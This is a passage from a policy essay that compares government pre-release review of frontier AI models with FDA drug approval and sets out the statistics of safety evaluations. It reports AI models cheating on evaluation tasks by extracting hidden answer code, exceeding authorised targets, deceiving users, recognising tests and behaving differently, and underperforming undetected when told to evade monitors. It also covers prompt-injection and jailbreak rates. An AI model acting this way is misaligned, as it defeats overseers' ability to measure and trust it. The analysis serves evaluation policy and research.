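The government's best defence is that a model able to break into computer systems is a dual-use technology, useful to both civilians and attackers. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades. Speed also matters, because if the Amazon jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, anyone who found it could have used it while the government waited for Congress to pass a law.

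The government also has good reason to classify the tests. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them without making it safer, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses American officials fear most. But this doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long specified the key lengths that required a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that make a model "covered" without publishing the tests. The government can evidently publish general guidance in this field when it wants to. In October the NSA and two other agencies issued ten recommended practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes in detail.

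Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made that argument on 26 June, citing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, had described to Politico an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved.

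The Cato Institute called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and inferred from the suspension that companies refusing the supposedly voluntary tests would face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic's refusal came later, when the government asked it to fix or withdraw the model. The case suggests that undergoing government testing did not guarantee that a developer could keep selling its model.

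De Mooy's remedy is a review with published triggers, a fixed maximum length, written reasons and an appeal. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. That default would protect developers from indefinite delay. As with the American AI Security Act, though, some models would be released before testing was finished.

### How the reviews compare with approval regulation

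Approval regulation combines compulsory testing with a veto. In June 2026 the government had only part of each, and the two were not connected. Testing was voluntary, and the order that set up the review gave officials no power to refuse a release. Officials could impose restrictions under the export controls, but these did not require a set of tests. The one formal restriction came three days after release, in response to another company's report, and ended through private negotiation.

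Developers also did not know the standard in advance. Anthropic argued that no company can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model that has a narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases. A test that every model fails cannot help a regulator tell safe models from dangerous ones. If officials act against only some of the models that fail, they must be using some other standard.

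An unknown standard also makes evidence more expensive. Suppose there are ten plausible tests, each costing $20 million, and officials care about only one. A developer that knows which test it is spends $20 million. Without that knowledge, it must either spend $200 million on all ten or pick one and accept a nine in ten chance of being wrong. A large company might pay for all ten, but a small one probably couldn't, so the smaller companies' complaint about secrecy matters even if the review itself is fair.

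The episode did produce some new evidence. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models, built the new classifier and let government researchers test it, all within 18 days. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easily others could find them. Anthropic would probably have investigated the Amazon report anyway, but the loss of its newest products gave it a strong reason to hurry. This gives modest support to the theory that a veto forces firms to provide information. It is weaker evidence about routine testing before release, since Anthropic had been working with the government on that for nearly two years.

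The threat of suspension could also make evidence harder to gather. If one outside report can take a model off the market, a developer has a reason to limit outsiders' access to its next model. Anthropic instead opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5, but a company in a weaker position might not do the same.

Buyers learned much less than the buyer-confidence model assumes. The government published no test results for Fable 5, and Anthropic is the only public source for the claim that federal researchers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Business customers mainly learned that a supplier's best model could become unavailable overnight. Greenberg Traurig advised them to trace every internal tool that might send a request to Fable 5, including tools that switch automatically to the newest model. De Mooy notes that the government could encourage developers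 to take part by letting them say that their models had completed the 30-day review. But customers would have little reason to pay more for such a model while they can't find out what the review tests or whether any model has failed it.

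## Whether evaluations can supply the evidence that trials supply

Publishing the government's tests would let outsiders check them, but it wouldn't make the tests better at detecting danger. Drug regulators base approval mainly on pivotal trials, which are large, late-stage studies. Researchers have spent decades working out what makes such a trial trustworthy. Evaluations of AI models are much newer and differ from these trials in several ways.

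### What a pivotal trial provides

Before a pivotal trial begins, the company names a primary endpoint, the outcome that will be used to judge whether the drug works, such as the share of patients alive after two years. Without one, a company could measure 20 outcomes and report the best. If an ineffective drug has a 5 per cent chance of looking good on each of 20 independent outcomes, it has a 64 per cent chance of looking good on at least one.

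Researchers compare patients who take the drug with a control group, because some patients would have recovered anyway. They recruit people who have the disease, so the results should apply to later patients. The company calculates the trial's error rates in advance. By convention, an ineffective drug has at most a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, and an effective one has an 80 or 90 per cent chance of showing its effect.

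AI evaluations are usually weaker on each point. Developers choose many of their own tests and can change them. Within three weeks of publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for a model released in September, OpenAI had corrected results from a misconfigured health test. It had also added scores on new versions of some alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI was right to publish the corrections, but a drug regulator would expect final results from an agreed test before deciding.

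Most capability tests give tasks to a model alone, so they have no control group to show what people could have done without it. Testers can't draw a random sample of future users, who will include criminals and people using software that doesn't exist yet. Testers also have no agreed figure for how often a dangerous model would pass.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Some questions about AI do suit a conventional trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used one to test whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. In summer 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

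The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

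Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the interval around that estimate (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

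The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had replaced the models it tested by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for frontier models. The trial is better evidence that researchers can measure this kind of risk properly than of how dangerous any model now on sale is.

### How many tests would rule out a rare harm

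Some failures are so serious that a regulator would want to see none. If a model fails dangerously in a proportion *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. This is the basis of the earlier figure that 3,000 clean tests indicate a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000.

More generally, if a model completes *n* tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million tests without a failure. A widely used model might need that level of safety. If it carried out ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day, while a rate of one in 100 million would mean one failure every ten days.

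Running 300 million tests is sometimes possible for software. If each test were a short question that cost ten cents to run and grade, the total would be $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford. If each were a long task costing $100, the total would be $30 billion. An automated grader would have to mark most of the answers, and if it couldn't detect a certain kind of failure, running more tests wouldn't reveal it.

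Drug trials have the same statistical limit, which is why they can miss rare side effects. Regulators accept this partly because each case usually harms one patient, and doctors can report the early cases before many more people take the drug. If an AI model helped someone carry out a major attack, that single failure could harm far more people.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard it can be to interpret a clean score. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI ran 300 independent tests, that result would put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on Astra's failure rate on similar tasks. OpenAI warns in its system card that an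 absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Attackers and shared failures

The 3/*n* rule assumes that testers sample tasks in the same proportions as they will occur in use, but attackers look for the tasks that make a model fail. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 100,000 requests. Running 3,000 random tests gives only a 3 per cent chance of finding it, while an attacker who automatically tries 300,000 variations has a 95 per cent chance. The attacker can then reuse the successful request and share it with others.

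A small failure rate can still give good odds to an attacker who can try repeatedly. OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection hide hostile instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 tries for an even chance of success against Astra, compared with 18 against the earlier model. This is a large improvement, but a computer program can easily make 330 tries. Another OpenAI test counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attack in a series, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

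Failures may also be linked. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, testers have only 100 independent results. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent.

Copies of an AI model can also fail together after release, because they all have the same parameters. A drug that harms one patient in 1,000 will harm about 1,000 people in a million, and the first cases serve as a warning. A million copies of a model might pass every test and work safely for a year, then fail on the same day when they receive a new kind of input that the tests did not include.

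Testers may also fail to imagine the danger. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis. Both methods favour scenarios that people have already thought of, and the stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### Weak tests can make a model look safe

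A model may fail a test because the testers didn't give it enough time, suitable tools or good instructions. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capability. A drug company has a strong reason to run a careful trial of effectiveness, because a sloppy one may hide the drug's benefit. A developer testing its model for dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentive, because poor elicitation may make the model look harmless.

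Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, called a cyber range. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 7 to 65 per cent.

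AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 26 to 88 per cent. These results alone don't prove an improvement, because a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally capable. But the newer version also completed a second cyber range that the earlier one couldn't, which makes a real improvement more likely.

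For a regulator worried about misuse, a single success may matter more than the exact rate, because it proves that the model can carry out the attack. An attacker who succeeded 30 per cent of the time would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But AISI's test range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

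The model might also have done better with more computing power. Its performance was still improving when AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved only five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too, so a regulator that saw only the restricted test would have underestimated the model.

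### When the model cheats

METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon varied greatly depending on how it scored these attempts.

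| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Drug trials have a similar problem when patients drop out, and researchers normally decide in advance how to count them. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. METR also had a rule, but the best rule depends on what the regulator wants to know. An attempt that exploits a bug in the test is little evidence of a model's ability to do the assigned work, but it may be strong evidence of the model's ability to break into computer systems.

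METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said this requirement had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

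### Models that recognise a test

Unlike drugs, AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked them to identify the tests. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families.

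These scores depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions could lead them to underestimate a model's ability, and that the real interactions looked more or less test-like depending on which model had produced them. They also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that it considers this unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

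There is some evidence that models recognise tests and that this changes their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Covert misbehaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they added reasoning about being tested. Because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that recognising a test can alter the result.

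Observational evidence is harder to interpret. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it didn't. But an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* concludes that suspicion doesn't appear to influence outcomes systematically, and describes one case in which the model suspected a test but still took the unsafe action. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which replicated test recognition in 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark should specify which kind of awareness it measures.

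A model could also hide its ability by deliberately underperforming in evaluations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could do this without being detected by systems that read its reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord.

This possibility makes good evaluation results ambiguous, whereas fewer side effects in a drug trial are good news. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

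Car regulators have dealt with a comparable problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI regulator could similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, though before release it would have to rely on use by the developer's own staff or a small group of customers.

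### Capability scores as surrogate endpoints

A capability score resembles a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour growth in a cancer trial, and surrogates can be misleading. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to prevent sudden deaths. A large trial reported in 1991 found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate, with 63 deaths among the 755 patients who took one of them and 26 among the 743 who took a placebo.

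Biology benchmarks may be a poor surrogate for the danger a model poses in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet beginners who used such models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than beginners without them. Participants struggled to get accurate answers on some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial was too small to show that the benchmarks were wrong, but it shows that a regulator can't infer a person's chance of success from a model's score.

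Medical researchers test a surrogate by checking, over many trials, whether treatments that improve it also improve patients' health. To test a benchmark the same way, AI researchers would need many comparisons between a change in benchmark score and a change in what people achieved, and Hong and colleagues have supplied one.

A low capability score can still be useful, however higher scores relate to harm. If an attack requires a skill that a model clearly lacks, the model can't supply that skill to an attacker. This is the strongest argument for relying on evaluations, but it holds only if testers tried hard enough to bring out the skill.

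### Safety cases and the model OpenAI withheld

Evaluators don't need millions of tests if they can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If it fails every step of an attack despite good tools, ample computing power and expert help, a regulator doesn't need to know how it would respond to every possible request. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on this kind of argument. The argument no longer works once a model has the capability. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the company's case for release has to depend on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

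A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, a rule introduced after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. A safety case for an AI model might combine tests of the model's capabilities, attempts to break its safeguards, studies of its internal workings and monitoring after release.

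Combining safeguards can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an attacker must get past a model's training to refuse, a separate filter and a monitor that alerts staff. If each fails once in 100 attacks and the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million. Testers would need three million clean trials to show this by testing the combined system, but only 300 clean trials of each safeguard to put each failure rate below 1 per cent. They could then be at least 85 per cent confident that all three limits hold.

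The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If an attack that defeats the model's training also has a one in ten chance of defeating the filter, the combined rate rises to one in 100,000. Testers can check for such linked failures by attacking the safeguards together. A safety case also depends on the quality of its evidence, and Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the industry's primary evidence for such cases. If a model behaves differently during tests than in deployment, several parts of the argument could fail at once.

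Evaluations can already change a release decision. In late September, they led OpenAI to postpone the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users and exceeded its instructions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, so OpenAI delayed a more capable product.

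Here the earlier model served as a kind of control group, and the behaviour was probably common enough to measure. If a model misbehaves in one task in 20, 100 independent tests have a 99 per cent chance of catching it. Evaluations are much better at finding a problem this common than at proving that a rare one is absent.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Press accounts of the shelving give no test scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't judge from them how close the decision was. They also can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the underlying problem or trained the new model to do better on the tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that newer, unreleased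 models had become harder to control in internal tests and that some might never be released. The companies evidently take their own results seriously, but a regulator would need to see those results itself.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

Larger trials could show how much current models help people do dangerous work. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. A laboratory could run such trials continuously, using the same tasks and adding each new model as it appeared. Sceptics would have less reason to dismiss benchmarks if higher scores repeatedly went with higher success rates in these trials.

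Developers could also record predictions before release and let an independent body compare them with what happens afterwards. Suppose a developer predicts that its agents will exceed their instructions in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. If monitoring of ten million real tasks finds 800 cases, the prediction was right, while 50,000 cases would show that the tests had missed the problem. Real use provides far larger samples than testing before release can, but it isn't a safe way to gather evidence about catastrophes, because the regulator would have to let one happen.

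For those dangers, researchers could plant a known problem in some models, mix them with harmless ones, and ask evaluators to find the problems without telling them which models have one. The share of problems they missed would be an estimate of the chance that a dangerous model passes. Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true chance could be higher.

A regulator needs this figure to apply the cost-to-profit rule. In the earlier example of a release worth $10 billion, a dangerous model's chance of passing had to be below 0.1 per cent to deter its developer. Under the 3/*n* rule, evaluators would have to catch about 3,000 different planted dangers without missing one to show that the chance was that low. Evaluators who caught 95 out of 100 would fall far short of this, but they could still help a regulator stop most of the dangerous models whose developers did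 apply.

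## Weighing benefits against risks for a general-purpose model

Even if a regulator knew exactly how likely a model was to cause a disaster, it would still have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk. The FDA weighs benefits against risks for one drug, one use and one group of patients at a time.

### How the FDA weighs a drug

Every drug can harm someone, so in practice the legal requirement that a drug be safe means that its benefits must outweigh its risks for the patients and the use on its label. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), reviewers consider the disease, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefits, and its risks and any ways to manage them. For each, they record the evidence, the gaps in it and their conclusions. They then reach an overall judgement without calculating a score.

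The FDA may accept a side effect in one drug but refuse another drug because of it. It tolerates more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative, and less when safer treatments exist or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent an illness.

The FDA can also approve a risky drug for only some patients. Suppose a drug would save 60 of every 1,000 patients and kill 70. The FDA would refuse it, even if some well-informed patients wanted to take the chance. But if a blood test could identify a half of the patients that included all 60, and the deaths were split evenly between the halves, approving the drug for that half alone would save 60 people and kill 35.

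In most of these decisions, the people who take the risk are the ones who hope to benefit. Opioid painkillers are an exception, because other people may misuse them or swallow them by accident, and the FDA counts those harms too. It also considers the risk of transmission when it reviews vaccines and other products for infectious diseases.

### An error threshold for each disease

The FDA weighs benefit and risk qualitatively, but the statistical test a drug must pass is usually the same whatever the disease. The conventional 5 per cent threshold covers chance findings of harm as well as benefit, so an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to help. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm from wrongful approvals and refusals. Their result was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for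 pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure, and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. They rate the harm from each kind of mistake on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For approving an ineffective drug, the harm per patient is 0.07, their estimate of the harm from the side effects of medical treatment. For refusing an effective drug, it is the burden of the disease under existing treatments, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assume that half of all candidate drugs work. They also count harm during the trial, including harm from the delay to everyone waiting for the drug, and then find the combination of trial size and approval threshold that minimizes expected harm.

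In a hypothetical set of 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, 50 work, and each drug is tested in a trial with 1,027 patients per group, the number the working paper recommends. At the usual threshold, the FDA would approve about 40 of the effective drugs and one ineffective one. At the working paper's threshold of 27.9 per cent, it would approve 49 effective drugs and 14 ineffective ones. Although 13 more ineffective drugs would reach patients, the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones would fall by about four-fifths on the paper's scale.

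These results depend on the inputs. The working paper uses 0.07 for every drug, although some are far more toxic than others. A patient might also reasonably object to an approval system in which more than one approved drug in five doesn't work. Still, anyone who thinks the threshold is wrong has to say which number they would change. To set a threshold this way for AI models, a regulator would need to know the loss from each kind of mistake and estimate how many models are dangerous.

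### One model, many uses

The first difficulty is that a frontier model has no single purpose comparable to the disease a drug treats. One person uses it to look for cancer drugs and another to write party invitations. A regulator that set its threshold by the severity of the problem being solved would be lenient for the cancer research and strict for the invitations, but it has to make a single decision about the model. The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's method works best for particular applications of AI, where someone can check whether a product does its job. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for the underlying models.

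Benefits are also hard to add up. If a model gives 500 million people $20 worth of convenience each per year, the total is $10 billion a year, but each user's gain is too small for a trial to detect easily. Revenue is a poor measure of benefit because it leaves out what free users gain and includes money from customers who would have been just as happy with a rival product. The AI Now Institute complains that AI policy has concentrated on harm and largely assumed the benefits, whereas the FDA demands evidence of both.

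The benefit that matters is also only what the new model adds to existing ones. If people could get $8 billion of that $10 billion from models already on sale, approval is worth $2 billion. The FDA makes the same comparison when it considers existing treatments. A regulator would have to compare risks this way too, since criminals without access to the new model can use an old one.

Many of the people a model's failure would harm never chose to use it. A hospital patient whose records are stolen in an AI-assisted attack may get no benefit from the model that made the attack possible. Even in ordinary use, as the AI Now Institute points out, the user is often an employer or a government office, and the person affected is a job applicant or a claimant. A calculation in dollars treats the employer's gain as offsetting the applicant's loss. The FDA's treatment of opioids shows that a regulator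 can count harm to non-users, but for a frontier model such harm might be most of the risk.

Finally, a controlled trial cannot measure the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe. Researchers can compare what beginners achieve with and without AI, as Hong and colleagues did, but this measures help with a task rather than danger to society. Suppose a regulator gave a new model to a randomly chosen half of a city's residents, and one of them used it to shut down the power grid. Both halves would lose electricity, so comparing them would not reveal the harm.

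### A break-even calculation

Setting these difficulties aside for a moment, suppose that a model would bring benefits of $10 billion over a year, and that the only serious danger is a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Approval breaks even if the chance of the catastrophe during that year is 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $1 trillion is $10 billion. (The formula given earlier yields 0.99 per cent, since it assumes that a harmful product brings no benefit.)

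| Chance of catastrophe in the year | Expected loss | Expected net result of release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Gain of $9 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | Zero |
| 5% | $50 billion | Loss of $40 billion |

A month's delay costs about $0.83 billion in lost benefits. If the regulator would otherwise release the model today, a month of further testing and repair is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.083 percentage points. This is impossible for a model with a 0.05 per cent chance, since removing the whole risk would save only $0.5 billion. If the chance is 5 per cent, halving it in a month would also achieve nothing by itself, because the regulator should still refuse a model with a 2.5 per cent chance. Testing is therefore most valuable for models fairly near the break-even point.

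Informed people disagree enough to fall on opposite sides of that point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of argument didn't close the gap. A regulator can't put those figures into the table, because they concern all of AI over most of a century and a loss far greater than $1 trillion. But they differ by a factor of eight. If two groups of advisers disagreed by the same factor about this model, with 1 per cent as the proportional midpoint, their estimates would be 0.35 per cent and 2.8 per cent. The first group would recommend release, with an expected gain of $6.5 billion, and the second would expect a loss of $18 billion.

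Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the problem, because one extreme estimate can in effect decide the case. If nine advisers say 0.1 per cent and the tenth says 20 per cent, the average is about 2 per cent.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each would put the cost of human extinction at $80,000 trillion, and approving the $10 billion model would break even if its chance of causing extinction were one in eight million. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to release the model, if one fears extinction and the other fears a very bad cyberattack.

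### Choosing without a probability

The White House requires a cost-benefit analysis for every significant federal regulation. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), this method does not adequately address cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities reasonably reliably, and decision scientists have not agreed on what to do instead.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. Under Knightian uncertainty, a regulator can list the possible outcomes but has no basis for saying how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell think some of frontier AI's harms may be ones nobody has imagined, which is worse than Knightian uncertainty because even the list of outcomes is incomplete.

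A Bayesian regulator would start with an estimate made before testing, called a prior, and revise it as results came in. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials describes the prior as information from before the study, not as someone's subjective belief, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses that description. The approach works for drugs because earlier trials and similar medicines supply the prior, but there is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes.

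In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, separates pure uncertainty from cases where the probability lies within known limits. He recommends break-even analysis for the bounded cases. In the example, a regulator should approve the model if it knows only that the chance of harm is between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent, and refuse if the range is 2 to 10 per cent. If the range is 0.1 to 5 per cent, the method doesn't settle the decision.

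One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the example shows why. Suppose the chance lies between 0.01 and 3 per cent. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 1.5 per cent and the regulator should refuse. If each tenfold interval within the range is equally likely instead, the average is about 0.5 per cent and it should approve. The evidence favours neither assumption.

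#### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, a regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of release is a loss of $1 trillion, and the worst outcome of refusal seems to be the loss of $10 billion in benefits, so the regulator refuses the model.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for situations in which the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner, who built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions, added that the threat must be realistic. He imagines a choice between two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds.

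Sunstein considers four objections. The first is that the rule is trivial if caution costs almost nothing, since everyone would be cautious anyway, while real precautions usually cost a great deal. The second is that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow it. He answers that this second objection relies on examples with known odds, where maximin doesn't apply, but concedes that it has some force when uncertainty is bounded. If the chance of catastrophe were certainly between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, a regulator using maximin would still refuse to approve the model, even though the expected loss would be at most $500 million.

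The third objection, which Sunstein attributes to Milton Friedman among others, is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist, because people's choices always imply some probability. He replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and that nobody would take the probabilities implied by those choices as a measure of the real danger. The fourth objection is that pure uncertainty is rare. Sunstein largely agrees, but thinks regulators may face something like it early in a pandemic or with a new technology. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

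His most damaging point is that precautions can also have bad worst cases. Suppose a regulator refuses a model that would have helped scientists stop a pandemic costing $1 trillion. Refusal would then have as bad a worst case as release, and maximin would no longer favour it. The regulator can avoid this result only by judging the pandemic too improbable to count.

Sunstein therefore suggests comparing how much worse the worst case is with how much society gives up to avoid it, which people can often do roughly without probabilities. In the example, the catastrophe is 100 times as large as the benefit, and $10 billion is well under a thousandth of annual US GDP. Refusing one such model looks like cheap insurance, but refusing 20 would cost $200 billion a year and make it much harder to defend the condition that society cares little for the gains.

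#### Fixed ceilings

Nuclear and aviation regulators often set a limit on risk in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for the chance of severe core damage. Aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per hour of flight. An aircraft maker can't win approval for a design more dangerous than this by showing that it would carry more passengers.

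A ceiling protects people who get no benefit from the product and gives developers a fixed target. But if the regulator in the example adopted the nuclear figure of 0.01 per cent a year, it would refuse a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and an expected net gain of $9 billion. A supporter of ceilings might accept that loss because the $9 billion would go to users, while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

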